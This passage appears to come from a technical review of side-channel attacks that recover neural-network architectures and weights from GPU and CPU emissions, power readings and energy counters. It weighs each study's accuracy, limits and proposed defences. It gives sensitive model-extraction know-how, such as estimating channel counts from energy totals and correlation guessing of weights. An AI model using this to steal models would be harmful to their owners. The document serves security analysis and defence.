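The researchers then used reconstructed architectures to craft adversarial images against five targets. These images succeeded about 20 percentage points more often than a baseline they call an ensemble. But the ensemble's success rates match the average of the five standard substitutes they tried separately, so the baseline is in effect an attacker who picks one of the five at random. An attacker who guessed the right architecture family could sometimes do just as well. Against ResNet-101, images made with an ordinary ResNet-34 succeeded in 56 per cent of attempts on one dataset, the same rate as images made with ModelSpy's reconstruction.

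### Distance and walls

Xiao and colleagues tested other conditions on one card, the RTX 3060 Ti, with 100 of the test networks:

| Condition | Layer segmentation | Hyperparameters |
|---|---|---|
| No obstacle, short range | 97.1% | 88.4% |
| Wooden wall | 96.0% | 87.7% |
| Glass wall | 96.3% | 87.3% |
| Concrete wall | 96.1% | 85.7% |
| 5 metres | 86.7% | 81.7% |
| 7 metres | 42.3% | not stated |

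Accuracy drops sharply after five metres. A score of 42.3 per cent probably has little practical value, since labelling everything as a convolution would have scored 75 per cent on Maia and colleagues' test data. The paper gives ModelSpy's range as six metres, but its main accuracy figures come from one metre. In a preliminary experiment, a larger dish antenna worked from more than ten metres away, though the researchers do not say how accurately.

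The walls had little effect. The researchers do not give the distance for these tests, but the figures without a wall match their other short-range results. They report no test through a wall at five or six metres, where the signal is already weak and a concrete wall could have a much larger effect.

### What counts as an unseen network

Xiao and colleagues describe the 260 test networks as unseen because none of them appeared in the training data, but they came from the same sources as the training networks. Some were random variations on well-known families, including AlexNet, VGG, ResNet and BERT, and others came from the same random generators. A ResNet in the test set, for example, probably closely resembled many networks in the training set.

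The results therefore show that ModelSpy can reconstruct new combinations of familiar layers. A stricter test would leave a whole family, such as ResNet, out of training. The closest test in the paper is an adversarial attack on a Vision Transformer, an image classifier outside the families the paper names. The attack worked as well with the reconstructed architecture as with the true one on one dataset, and nearly as well on the other. However, the random training networks included transformers with the same basic parts.

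Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that ModelSpy's training data must include the layer types and hyperparameters of the network being recovered. It works less well on unusual designs, such as convolutions with even-sized kernels. This matters because a company is more likely to keep an architecture secret if it contains something new. As in the magnetic experiments, even a correct sequence of layers does not show where each shortcut begins.

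### Other GPUs and software

The main results came from the same GPU models that ModelSpy trained on, and the researchers appear to have used only one card of each. They also tested ModelSpy on cards it had not trained on:

| Training and test cards | Layer segmentation | Hyperparameters |
|---|---|---|
| The same card | 97.6% | 94.0% |
| Different cards in the 30 series | 91.6% | 84.1% |
| Different cards in the 40 series | 85.5% | 79.6% |
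| Cards from different series | 70.5% | 67.7% |

(The paper's text swaps the segmentation figures for the 30 and 40 series, but its detailed results give them as shown here.) Between generations, segmentation accuracy ranged from 60.3 to 79.2 per cent. An attacker would therefore need a card from at least the same generation as the target's, and preferably the same model. Buying one is easy if the attacker knows which card the target uses. Zhan and colleagues suggest that an attacker who doesn't know could narrow down the options from the radio signal, because GPUs have different sets of memory clock frequencies.

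Software matters at least as much. When ModelSpy was trained on networks running in PyTorch and tested on ones running in TensorFlow, another common framework, its segmentation accuracy fell from 97.1 to 66.9 per cent. In the opposite direction, it fell from 94.8 to 82.8 per cent. The two frameworks can carry out the same layer in different ways, which changes the layer's trace.

Training on both frameworks solved the problem, giving 97.5 per cent accuracy on PyTorch and 95.0 per cent on TensorFlow. An attacker can therefore prepare for a known set of programs, and automatic labelling makes this fairly easy. The attacker cannot prepare this way for private software they cannot run. Large AI companies often write their own GPU kernels, so their traces could differ from anything in the training data.

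Xiao and colleagues propose treating each fused combination as a new layer type when software fuses operations into one GPU kernel. They say this caused little loss of accuracy apart from occasional errors with normalisation layers, but give no figures.

### Evidence for large language models

ModelSpy's accuracy figures for transformers come from tests on BERT variants and random designs. BERT reads a whole text at once, whereas chatbots produce answers one token at a time. The paper also shows traces labelled "ChatGPT" and "Llama" as evidence that ModelSpy could extend to such models, but it marks no layers on these traces and reports no recovered architecture or accuracy for them.

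Xiao and colleagues do not say which model produced the "ChatGPT" trace. It cannot have been the ChatGPT service, which runs on OpenAI's servers rather than on a consumer graphics card, so they may have used a small public model of similar design. The visible rhythms in the traces suggest that a language model's repeated blocks affect the radio signal. But these blocks are nearly identical in most language models, so an attacker would need to count them and measure their width to learn anything new.

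### What would change in a data centre

All the far-field experiments on neural networks used consumer graphics cards. Data-centre GPUs have their memory inside the processor's package, so their emissions may differ in frequency and strength. An overview in Computer Architecture Today treats physical side channels as mainly a threat to edge devices, and shared hardware as the more common route of attack in the cloud.

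A server rack would also contain many GPUs emitting at the same time. An antenna can distinguish two sources only if the angle between them, in radians, is larger than roughly the wavelength divided by the antenna's width. The ModelSpy experiments used waves about 6 centimetres long, and the larger of the two antennas was 20 centimetres wide, which gives an angle of 0.3 radians. At five metres, that angle spans 1.5 metres, more than the width of two standard racks. To separate GPUs five centimetres apart at that distance, an attacker would need an array of antennas about six metres wide.

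Signals can be separated by frequency as well as by direction. Zhan and colleagues told two similar GPUs apart this way, since no two clocks run at exactly the same frequency. However, they used the memory clock's own emission, and only to see when each GPU changed speed. The far-field studies of neural networks did not try to reconstruct layers from one GPU among many.

Large language models add another difficulty because they often run on several GPUs. If each GPU runs a different group of layers, the attacker must reconstruct each group and put the groups in order. If the GPUs divide every layer between them, each GPU's trace shows only part of each layer. For example, a layer with 64 attention heads divided equally among eight GPUs would look like an eight-head layer on each. Xiao and colleagues discuss only the first arrangement. They suggest using several antennas but leave this to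 future work.

The available evidence on shielding comes from simpler signals. Zhan and colleagues put their test computer in an all-metal case and could still detect the memory clock from three metres or more in many directions. When they taped shielding fabric to a case, simple analysis no longer found the signal, but their processing methods could still detect when the GPU changed speed. Ordinary metal cases have openings for air and cables, so these tests do not show how well a sealed enclosure would work.

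In *Kraken*, Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues (2026) detected faint traces of a language model's weights from one metre away through glass. They expect metal shielding to stop far-field leakage. In *Turning GPU into an FM Radio*, Xiao, Feng and Han (2026) also say that emissions at these frequencies can be shielded. Neither team measured how much shielding would prevent layer reconstruction. Some specialists are already considering such protection for the largest facilities. The agenda for a July 2026 workshop on data-centre security, published by NIST (2026), the US standards agency, included a talk on protecting frontier AI data centres from emanations.

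### Jamming and other defences

Xiao and colleagues propose two countermeasures, and both have a cost. The first is jamming, which means transmitting radio noise to drown out the GPU's emissions. Their evidence comes from a test with an ordinary Wi-Fi access point, which transmitted close to the frequency ModelSpy was recording:

| Position of the access point | Layer segmentation | Hyperparameters |
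|---|---|---|
| None nearby | 97.1% | 88.4% |
| 2 metres from the computer | 96.6% | 85.5% |
| 1 metre from the computer | 88.4% | 80.7% |

Even at one metre, the access point left most layers readable. A jammer would have to be much stronger or closer, and cover the whole band from 5 to 6 gigahertz, where it would also disrupt Wi-Fi. The attacker might then switch to another frequency. Liang and colleagues, for instance, recorded their RTX 2080 at 1.7 gigahertz.

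The second countermeasure is to run other networks on the same GPU, so that their emissions mix with those of the network being protected. Xiao and colleagues did not test this against ModelSpy. They warn that it could make each answer take much longer, and the earlier magnetic experiments suggest that the extra work would need to use about as much of the GPU as the network itself. AlphaGalileo's *AI Blueprints Stolen with a Single Antenna... Countermeasures Also Proposed*, a press release about the research, describes these proposals as "corresponding defense technologies", which overstates how developed they are, since the paper covers them in a single paragraph.

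Liang and colleagues suggest two changes to the network instead. The first is to shrink its input images. On the RTX 2080, a single 96×96 image was enough to reveal the layers, but a batch of three 28×28 images was not. However, smaller images can make the network less accurate. The second is to insert many short layers, such as ten extra ReLUs in a row. These don't affect the network's output, because applying ReLU again changes nothing. But an attacker who knew about the defence could delete the repeated layers from the reconstruction.

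GPU manufacturers could reduce the emissions at their source. When Zhan and colleagues reported their findings, NVIDIA replied that it was continually looking for ways to minimise emissions and would consider the results in future designs. AMD replied that it had found no effective fix.

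## From 2023: power readings available to software, and the move to transformers

Most modern processors and GPUs measure their own power draw, which helps operators manage heat and electricity costs. Software can read these measurements, so an observer does not always need an antenna or a magnetic sensor. The readings update much more slowly than those from an external sensor, but since 2023 researchers have used them to reconstruct networks on CPUs and to identify networks on GPUs.

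### What a power reading covers

Most NVIDIA GPUs pass their supply current through small resistors on the circuit board. The voltage across a resistor shows how much current is flowing, and the card calculates its power draw from that. Users can read the result with nvidia-smi, a command included with the GPU's driver, or through the NVML software library. Neither normally requires administrator rights.

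Yang, Adámek and Armour (2023), in *Part-time Power Measurements*, tested how these readings behave on more than 70 GPUs. They ran a program that switched between high and low power at a known rate, then compared this pattern with the readings. Most cards produced a new reading only 10 to 50 times a second, and the period that each reading covered varied widely:

| GPU and setting | Time between readings | Period each reading covers |
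|---|---|---|
| V100 | 20 ms | 10 ms |
| A100 | 100 ms | 25 ms |
| RTX 3090, instant setting | 100 ms | 100 ms |
| RTX 3090, default setting | 100 ms | 1 second |
| H100, instant setting | 100 ms | 25 ms |
| H100, default setting | 100 ms | 1 second |

A reading that covers 100 milliseconds averages the power the GPU drew in that time. If a convolution draws 300 watts for 24 milliseconds and lighter layers draw 200 watts for the other 76, the reading is 224 watts. A convolution that draws 250 watts for 48 milliseconds, followed by the same lighter layers for the other 52, gives the same reading.

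The A100 has a different problem, because its sensor measures power for only a quarter of the running time. A 24-millisecond layer has about an even chance of falling entirely between two measurements. When Yang and colleagues ran the same GPU kernel repeatedly on an A100, the readings ranged from 80 to 200 watts. Single layers are even harder to detect on newer chips because they finish faster. On a B200, more than 800 convolutions like the one in the earlier example would fit into a tenth of a second.

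According to *PowerSensor3* (2025), energy researchers work around the slow power readings by running their GPU kernels for several orders of magnitude longer than normal. Someone observing another person's program cannot lengthen its kernels this way.

Some chips also have an energy counter, which keeps a running total of the energy used. The difference between two readings gives all the energy used between them, so no activity goes unmeasured. *Fine-Grained Power and Energy Attribution on AMD GPU/APU-Based Exascale Nodes* (2026) reports that the energy counter on AMD's data-centre GPUs refreshes at least every few milliseconds, while their average power reading takes a few seconds to register a jump from idle to full power. Intel and AMD processors have a similar counter called RAPL, which software can read about 1,000 times a second.

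### Reconstructing networks from a CPU's energy counter

*DeepTheft* (Gao, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) used RAPL to reconstruct networks running on an Intel processor. The attacker and the target had separate containers, which are isolated environments on a shared machine. The attacker sent the target a batch of images and recorded the energy used by the processor cores and the memory. Linux already limited RAPL to administrators, but Docker, which ran the containers, still let the containers read it.

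The researchers created 11,152 image classifiers with 2 to 152 layers. About half were variations on VGG and ResNet, and most of the rest were random designs. They trained the recovery model on 10,000 of these networks and tested it on the other 1,152. It labelled 99.3 per cent of time steps correctly, and the normalised edit distance averaged 0.0025. Maia and colleagues had averaged 0.118 with their magnetic sensor, which took 47 times as many measurements a second.

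DeepTheft could use a low sampling rate because the layers it measured ran slowly. With batches of 64 to 256 images on an ordinary processor, a layer lasted about a second on average, long enough for 1,024 measurements. The magnetic sensor would collect about as many during the 24-millisecond convolution in the earlier example. Short layers were still difficult. In one trace, a fully connected layer produced only one or two measurements, while a single convolution produced more than half of the total.

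Gao and colleagues therefore trained the recovery model to give each layer equal weight, however long it lasted. When they trained on a smaller set of 500 networks, the edit distance was 0.04 with this rule and 0.16 without it. The recovery model from the magnetic experiments, retrained on the same 500 networks, averaged 0.46.

DeepTheft also recovered the number of output channels in each convolution. It first estimated the total number of multiply-and-add steps from the layer's part of the trace:

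steps = input channels × kernel width² × output channels × output height × output width × batch size

The attacker knows the batch size and has already estimated everything except the number of output channels. For the earlier convolution, the other terms multiply to about 462 million. Dividing the total of 118 billion steps by this gives about 256 channels. DeepTheft then rounds the result to the nearest power of two, so an estimate of 280 would still become 256. This method gave an F1 score of 0.989 for channel counts, compared with 0.933 for estimating them directly.

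Rounding helps only if the network's layer sizes follow the same convention, so a layer with 100 channels would be wrongly recovered as having 128. The test networks were not in the recovery model's training data, so this is reconstruction, but they came from the same families and generators as the training networks. None was a transformer, and running large batches of images on a small CPU differs greatly from how companies run language models today.

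The method's accuracy also depended on the processor. On a different Intel chip, the edit distance rose to 0.40, but further training on traces of 100 architectures from that chip reduced it to 0.02. Running an ordinary web server on the same machine raised the edit distance from 0.02 to 0.05, and running a program that kept the machine very busy raised it to 0.53.

### Identifying networks from totals

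RAPL gives about 100 readings in the time a modern NVIDIA GPU gives one, and layers usually run much faster on a GPU. An attacker may still be able to identify a network from totals over its whole run. *EZClone* (O'Brien Weiss, Alves and Kundu, 2023) tested this with NVIDIA's profiler, which lists the GPU kernels a program uses, along with the number of calls to each and their total, average, shortest and longest running times. In the mode *EZClone* used, the profiler does not record the order in which the kernels ran.

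The attacker can run the network as a program but cannot see its code, as would be true of a customer if a company sold its model in that form. The attacker also needs administrator rights to use the profiler, unless someone has removed that requirement. The test covered 36 image classifiers that come with PyTorch, each processing ten images one at a time on a Quadro RTX 8000.

The best classifier identified all 36 networks correctly. It needed only three figures: the total time in one kernel that handles values individually, the average time of a normalisation kernel, and the total time in a convolution kernel. With 25 such figures, one profile of each network was enough for training. Accuracy stayed at 100 per cent when the target networks had different weights and ten output categories instead of 1,000.

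Kernel names and running times are far more detailed than a power reading. When O'Brien Weiss and colleagues used only summaries of the GPU's power, temperature and clock speeds, the best accuracy fell to 60 per cent, still well above the 3 per cent expected from guessing.

EZClone can only identify networks on its list, and all 36 were conventional image classifiers. It was also less accurate when trained on one GPU and tested on another, a Tesla T4, where the best classifier chose the right network in 72 per cent of cases and the right family in 97 per cent. Its success still matters for defences, because limiting how often an attacker can take measurements does little if totals are enough to identify a network.

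### Energon and the first transformers

*Energon* (Chaudhuri, Shukla and colleagues, 2025) uses only power and temperature readings from nvidia-smi. In its threat model, the attacker rents part of a GPU. The sensors measure the whole card, so the attacker's readings also reflect another tenant's work, even if software has divided the GPU between them.

The researchers recorded an A40, a data-centre GPU, for two minutes at seven readings a second. They collected 100 traces of each model, using 80 for training and 20 for testing. Larger models drew more power and warmed the card faster. The A40 belongs to the same generation as the RTX 3090. If it behaved the same way at the default setting, each reading was an average over a full second, which is too long to show individual layers.

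The public models were eight language models and eight image classifiers. Energon first predicted which family a model belonged to, then chose between members of that family:

| Task | Choices | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Family of a language model | 4 | 89% |
| Which T5 model | 4 | 100% |
| Which Meta language model | 2 | 100% |
| Family of an image classifier | 4 | 85% |
| Which Google, Meta or Microsoft image classifier | 2 or 3 | 100% |

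In the second step, the classifier only had to recognise a model it had seen in training, because each of the four T5 models has a different number of attention heads. Chaudhuri and colleagues describe this step as predicting the number of heads or layers. The first step is also easier than it looks, because half of the language models belong to the T5 family and always answering "T5" would be right 50 per cent of the time.

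They also built nine transformers, with 6 to 48 layers and 8 to 32 heads. Energon always predicted the number of heads correctly, and it chose between four layer counts with 96 per cent accuracy. These designs also appeared in both training and testing, so the study shows that Energon can identify models it was trained on, but does not show that it could work out the dimensions of a new one.

The researchers let the GPU cool to 28°C before each trace, which made recording conditions unusually regular and the warming curves easy to compare. They argue that a real attacker would not need this step because a server runs the same model continuously, but the load on a public service varies. In a separate test, average accuracy on language-model families remained at 89 per cent while another program multiplied matrices on the same GPU. Similar interference had ruined layer-by-layer reconstruction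 in the magnetic experiments, but choosing between a few known models requires much less detail.

The language models were small by current standards, with at most about 3 billion parameters. They also used an older design, in which an encoder processes the input and a decoder generates the output. Most chatbots use only a decoder.

### Depth, width and the way a model is served

A convolutional network can change its kernel size, channel count and grid size from layer to layer. A transformer mostly repeats one block with the same dimensions, so the main unknowns are its depth (the number of blocks) and its width (how many numbers represent each token inside the network). In a common design, each block has about 12 × width² weights, so

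weights ≈ 12 × depth × width²

The GPU performs roughly two operations per weight for each token, so total time or energy can indicate a model's approximate size but not its shape. For example, a model with 36 blocks and a width of 4,096 has about 7.2 billion weights in its blocks, and so does one with 64 blocks and a width of 3,072. The number of attention heads is even harder to infer from a total, because designers usually divide a fixed width among the heads, so changing the number of heads barely changes the amount of arithmetic.

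An observer has to count a model's blocks to separate its depth from its width. The small Llama model in the megakernel study took just over a millisecond to generate a token. A power reading that covered 100 milliseconds would average the power used over 80 to 90 tokens, each of which passes through every block.

The software that serves a language model changes the trace in other ways:

- **Caching.** Servers normally store intermediate results for earlier tokens. Without this cache, a model that writes 100 tokens must process 1 + 2 + … + 100 = 5,050 tokens in total, even with no prompt. With the cache, it processes each token once. Chaudhuri and colleagues saw power rise in steps as a translation grew longer, which they explain by the decoder's growing input. A cache would flatten most of that staircase, although attention would still read more stored data for each new token.
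- **Batching.** A busy server handles many requests together, some still reading a prompt and others already producing an answer. Its power draw then depends on traffic as well as on the model.
- **Quantisation.** Operators often store weights with fewer bits to save memory. An 8-bit model moves about as much weight data as a 16-bit model with half as many weights, so an observer who does not know the precision could misjudge the size by a factor of two.

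In a mixture-of-experts model, each token uses only part of the model, so the full model may be much larger than its energy use suggests. If the operator splits a model across several GPUs, each card's readings cover only a share of the work. Some servers also use speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts tokens and a larger one checks them, so a trace would combine the activity of both. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026), a survey of protected hardware, notes that researchers have not systematically studied how attention, the cache or speculative decoding leak information on such hardware.

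### Language models in the studies of 2026

Energon's eight language models still appear to be the largest set that researchers have distinguished using a GPU's own power readings. The 2026 studies with larger sets used other signals. According to *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs* (2026), recent attacks on language-model services use shared hardware and network traffic rather than physical emissions.

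Gu and colleagues identified 20 language models from delays caused by GPU kernel launches. *PAGE404* (2026) also covers 20 models, but it uses delays that occur when a GPU moves blocks of memory. Its design includes a useful test that Energon lacks: training on a machine from one provider and testing on the same type of machine at another, with different driver and CUDA versions.

Identifying a model from a list of 20 is harder than identifying one from Energon's list of eight, but in both tasks the attacker only picks from known models. An attacker who faced a private model would at best learn which public model it resembled. That might be enough if the private model was built on a public design, but there is no evidence yet that slow power readings would reveal the depth or width of a new design.

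### Restricting the readings

After earlier researchers showed that RAPL could leak secrets, Linux began to return zero when ordinary users read it. Gao and colleagues reported in July 2023 that Docker still allowed access to RAPL, and Docker's security team planned a fix for that September. They also found that several of Amazon's larger virtual machines still gave customers access, while the smaller ones they tried did not. A trace they recorded on one of the larger machines was similar in shape to the one from their own machine, but they did not reconstruct a network there.

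Blocking the energy counter did not stop the leak, because the processor also changes its clock frequency with its workload, and ordinary users could read that frequency 1,000 times a second. DeepTheft reconstructed networks from these readings with an edit distance of about 0.01.

In response to Energon, NVIDIA advised disabling GPU telemetry in sensitive settings. It also told Chaudhuri and colleagues that it was evaluating how much more telemetry it could safely expose. The researchers propose that only administrators should see power and temperature, while other users see utilisation and memory use and receive a warning if the GPU overheats. However, memory use can reveal a model's size more directly than power does, since 7.2 billion weights at 16-bit precision occupy about 14.4 gigabytes.

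The 2025 survey *Application-Specific Power Side-Channel Attacks and Countermeasures* describes another study that used nvidia-smi to classify convolutional networks. That study suggested limiting how often users can query nvidia-smi, or adding noise to the power draw. A rate limit would have to be strict to stop an attack like Energon, which used only seven readings a second.

Restrictions also affect people who use the readings for ordinary purposes. Yang and colleagues list studies that used the readings to estimate the carbon emissions of machine learning, reduce the energy use of radio astronomy and manage groups of inference servers. An external meter is more accurate, but it requires physical access, which Yang and colleagues had for only 20 of their GPUs and which cloud customers usually lack.

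The tradeoff in hiding power readings depends on whether customers share the GPU. If one customer has the whole card, its power readings reflect only that customer's work, so hiding them doesn't protect other customers. On a shared card, the readings include the neighbours' power draw, which can reveal information about their work and also makes the readings a poor measure of any one customer's energy use. Restricting readings only on shared GPUs therefore removes most of the risk between customers while hindering energy research much less than a general ban would.

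## From 2019: why weights are much harder to recover than architecture

A network's architecture determines which operations a GPU runs, in what order and for how long. The weights change almost none of this, because the GPU carries out the same multiplications whatever the numbers are. They affect only the bits inside each calculation, which in turn affect how much power it uses.

This effect can be large when all the numbers change at once. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) cites a test in which an NVIDIA A100 multiplied matrices of the same size, filled with either fixed or random values. The random values raised average power by 67 per cent but reduced speed by only about 4 per cent. The probable reason, according to *Understanding the Impact of Input Entropy on FPU, CPU, and GPU Power* (2022), is that random data makes more bits flip between 0 and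 1, which takes energy. Maia and colleagues found no difference between inputs in their measurements at the power cable, perhaps because one batch of ordinary images flips about as many bits as another.

The effect of a single weight is far smaller. The 3×3 convolution in the earlier examples has 589,824 weights, and each is used in only 200,704 of the layer's 118 billion multiply-and-add steps. An attacker has to separate each weight's effect from everything else the chip is doing.

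### Testing guesses against measured power

Cryptographers faced a similar problem with secret keys. In correlation power analysis, an attacker tests which guess at a secret value best predicts the power measured over many runs. Brier, Clavier and Olivier set out the method in 2004 in *Correlation Power Analysis with a Leakage Model*, using a simple model of a chip's power:

power = a × (number of bits that flip) + b

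Here a is a constant, and b covers noise and all other activity.

Suppose a chip multiplies a known input by a secret weight of 5, then writes the product over a stored zero. The number of bits that flip is the number of ones in the product's binary form. The attacker measures the power for five inputs and calculates how many ones each candidate weight would produce:

| Input | Measured power | Ones if weight is 3 | Ones if 5 | Ones if 7 | Ones if 10 |
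|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14.3 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| 3 | 17.6 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| 9 | 18.4 | 4 | 4 | 6 | 4 |
| 11 | 20.2 | 2 | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| 13 | 13.8 | 4 | 2 | 5 | 2 |
| **Correlation with power** | | −0.25 | 0.99 | 0.13 | 0.99 |

A correlation of 1 would mean that the predictions and the measurements rise and fall together perfectly. The attacker can rule out 3 and 7, but 10 fits just as well as 5, because doubling a binary number only adds a zero at the end. To choose between 5 and 10, the attacker needs a later step, such as when the chip adds the product to another number.

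In *CSI NN*, Batina and colleagues applied this method to networks on microcontrollers. In *Guess My Weight* (2026), Fillo, Mikulec and colleagues recovered one 32-bit weight from a microcontroller with a related method that ranks candidates by likelihood. With 171 traces, they found the exact value in 99 per cent of attempts. The wrong values that were hardest to rule out included a half, a quarter and a sixteenth of the true weight, for the same reason that 10 is hard to tell from 5.

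The conditions were very favourable to the attacker. Fillo and colleagues first recorded 50,000 profiling traces on the same board. The chip carried out each multiplication as a series of simple instructions. The target was the first weight in the first layer, so the attacker could directly set the input it was multiplied by.

Later weights are harder because a layer adds up its products step by step:

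new sum = previous sum + weight × input

To predict which bits flip, the attacker must know both the previous sum and the input. They therefore have to recover the weights in order, starting with the first layer, and an error in one weight can spoil the predictions for the next.

### Weights from small GPUs

Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues were the first to recover weights from a GPU's physical emissions, in *BarraCUDA* (2023; final version at USENIX Security 2025). They removed the heatsinks from two of NVIDIA's small Jetson boards and measured the electromagnetic field close to the chip. *Kraken*, also by Horvath and colleagues, extended the work to tensor cores, the units in newer GPUs that multiply small matrices in one instruction and do most of the computation in language models.

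| Study and board | Format of weights | Layers recovered | Weights and biases recovered | Traces needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *BarraCUDA*, Jetson Nano | 16-bit floating point | 2 | 9,564 | up to 20 million |
| *BarraCUDA*, Jetson Orin Nano | 8-bit integer | 1 | 316 | up to 3 million |
| *Kraken*, Jetson Orin Nano | 8-bit integer | 1 | 288 | 100,000 to 300,000 on average |

The *BarraCUDA* attacker knows the complete architecture and the inputs, and has an identical board for profiling. The attacker also has to study the compiled GPU code to find the order in which the code adds the products. The target was an EfficientNet image classifier with random rather than trained weights.

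Recording the traces on the Jetson Nano took ten days, and calculating each weight then took about six minutes. At that rate, the 9,564 values would take 40 days on one graphics card, and every further million weights would take 11 years. An attacker can divide the calculation among many cards, but Horvath and colleagues say recovering the full model was beyond their resources. They expected deeper layers to need no more traces than the first two, but later work contradicts this.

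Parallel hardware also makes weights harder to recover. On the Orin Nano, one instruction multiplies four weights by four inputs and adds the results, so the attacker may have to guess all four weights together. Four 8-bit weights have 4.3 billion possible combinations, compared with 256 possible values for one. *Influence of Parallelism in Vector-Multiplication Units on Correlation Power Analysis* (2026) describes the same problem on other chips, where the attacker must either guess every weight processed at once or place a probe close enough to measure one unit alone. The attacker can also set the other inputs to zero, which is simple in the first layer but harder in later layers, where the attacker controls the inputs only indirectly.

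The *Kraken* attack also used inputs that isolated one weight at a time, but it exploited some of the GPU's parallelism. A tensor core multiplies each weight by 16 different inputs at once, so Horvath and colleagues predicted the total number of bits that flip across all 16 results. This matches the chip's power better than a prediction for one result. They also combined several moments in each trace when the GPU used the same weight. In one example, they found the weight after only 10,000 traces by combining three such moments. They recovered every weight in the first layer of their two-layer network.

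### A language model at one metre

The *Kraken* study included an exploratory test on a much larger system, the language model Llama 3.2 1B running on an RTX 4090 graphics card. The radio traces showed a visible burst for each token the model generated, and the bursts lasted longer when the model processed more requests together. Horvath and colleagues call token count and batch size hyperparameters, but these describe how someone is using a model, not the dimensions of its layers. They did not recover the number of layers, the width or the number of attention heads, and they do not state the distance at which they recorded these traces.

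In the test at 100 centimetres, through a sheet of glass, the researchers targeted the eighth weight in each of three matrices in an attention layer. They assumed that the attacker already knew the first seven, which left 5,106 possible values. After two million recordings, the correct value ranked first for one matrix, fifth for another and twelfth for the third.

This is evidence that some information about weights reaches an antenna a metre away, but the attacker already knew most of the weights involved. The researchers estimate that without those seven known weights, each guess would also have to cover a 32-bit sum, giving about 22 trillion combinations for every weight. The attacker would also need to hold that sum constant between recordings, which is difficult in a language model because users can only choose among fixed tokens. Horvath and colleagues say exploiting this leak is not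 yet practical.

They suggest that models fine-tuned with LoRA, a technique that adapts a public model by training a small set of additional weights, would be an easier target. An attacker could download the public model and would need to recover only the added weights.

### What a perfect signal would reveal

*ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues, 2026) tests whether better sensors would be enough for an attacker to recover a full model. It simulates an attacker who knows the architecture and sees, without noise, exactly how many bits flip at each step. The attacker then estimates the weights one at a time, relying on earlier guesses even when they are wrong.

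For comparison, they simulated the same kind of attack on AES, the most widely used encryption standard. The figures for networks are for a copy that classifies images as accurately as the original:

| Target | Layers | Size | Noise-free traces needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AES key | – | 16 bytes | fewer than 10 |
| Small image classifier | 8 | 550,000 weights | 5,000 |
| VGG-11 | 11 | 9.7 million weights | 20,000 |
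| ResNet-18 | 21 | 11 million weights | more than 200,000 |

Depth matters much more than size. VGG-11 and ResNet-18 have similar numbers of weights, but ResNet-18 has almost twice as many layers, and the attack on it failed in the second-to-last layer even with ten times as many traces. That attempt used about 2,400 hours of GPU time, worth more than $5,000. Within VGG-11, the second layer needed about 500 traces, the third 1,000, the fourth 2,000 and the fifth 5,000.

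Exact recovery was harder still, and even 150,000 noise-free traces were not enough to find every weight of the eight-layer network. Qaiss and colleagues attribute the difficulty to two differences between neural networks and encryption.

### Rounding makes different weights look the same

The simulated networks use 16-bit floating-point numbers, which hold only about three significant decimal digits. Suppose a computer keeps exactly three digits, the input is 2, and the weight is either 0.411 or 0.412. The product is then 0.822 or 0.824, and the computer adds it to the sum so far:

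| Sum so far | New sum if weight is 0.411 | New sum if weight is 0.412 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.822 | 0.824 |
| 5.23 | 6.052, rounded to 6.05 | 6.054, rounded to 6.05 |
| 5,230 | 5,230.822, rounded to 5,230 | 5,230.824, rounded to 5,230 |

In the second row, both weights leave the same number in the chip, so even a perfect sensor cannot distinguish them with this input. In the third row, the product disappears, as would the product of any other weight of similar size.

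The sum usually grows as a layer adds more products, so rounding affects later weights most. For the second weight in a kernel, the true value and its nearest neighbour gave identical sums for about half of the inputs, and this proportion approached 100 per cent towards the end of the longest sums. The attacker then needs many more traces to find the rare inputs that distinguish the two candidates, and sometimes no such input exists.

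AES encryption, by contrast, uses exact operations on bits and is designed so that a small change in the key alters many bits of the result. A wrong guess at the key therefore soon produces wrong predictions.

### Deeper layers vary less

The attacker also needs the input to each multiplication to vary, because the method compares predictions across different inputs. Encryption makes data look more random, but an image classifier discards detail as it reduces thousands of different photographs to a few categories. ReLU layers also turn many values into zero. If a weight's input is always zero, the product is always zero, so the trace contains no information about the weight.

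In VGG-11, some weights in deep layers had so few distinct inputs that adding traces hardly helped. A convolution applies the same weights at many positions in an image, so Qaiss and colleagues attacked each weight at the position where its inputs varied most. With 40,000 traces, this produced a copy as accurate as the original, while an attack that always used the same position failed.

Photographs like those the network was trained on also gave better results than random pixels, which most earlier studies had used. When the researchers gave the eight-layer network random weights, the values in its deeper layers either grew too large for the 16-bit format or shrank towards zero, and the attack recovered no correct weights from those layers. Results from the first layers of a random network, such as those in *BarraCUDA*, are therefore weak evidence about a complete, trained network.

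### A working copy needs fewer traces

Unlike an encryption key, which is useless with one wrong bit, a copied network can work as well as the original even if its weights are slightly wrong. Adversarial images made using the 5,000-trace copy of the eight-layer network fooled the original about as often as images made using an exact replica.

Rounding explains much of this tolerance. If two neighbouring weights nearly always lead to the same sum, choosing the wrong one rarely changes the network's output. Qaiss and colleagues changed one weight by the smallest possible amount and found that, within a few additions, more than 80 per cent of the sums were the same as before. ReLU removes other errors by setting both the right and the wrong value to zero.

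Some errors do more damage, such as reversing the sign of every weight in a kernel. When all of a layer's inputs are zero or positive, this reversal barely changes the pattern of flipped bits. Two of the copies lost accuracy because the attack had reversed the signs for one image category. The researchers could detect the reversed signs from a few labelled images and correct them.

An attacker who recovers only the first few layers can keep them and train the rest. This took less training data than training every layer from scratch, and the resulting copies were more useful for crafting adversarial images.

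### Adding realistic noise

These copies still depend on an almost perfect signal. With random errors typically equal to four bit flips, copying the eight-layer network took about 200,000 traces instead of 5,000. With errors of 16 bit flips, 800,000 traces were not enough.

Real measurements are much noisier. Qaiss and colleagues estimated the noise in *BarraCUDA* by adjusting their simulation until it gave similar results. The best match was an error equal to 850 bit flips, far more than the 16 bits in a 16-bit number. They got this match only by giving the simulated attacker the correct earlier weights, as *BarraCUDA* had done.

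They then simulated an attack on a trained EfficientNet without that help. With 12.24 million traces, it exactly recovered 33.9 per cent of the weights in the first layer and 1.74 per cent in the second. Recovering the first layer alone would therefore take more than ten million traces.

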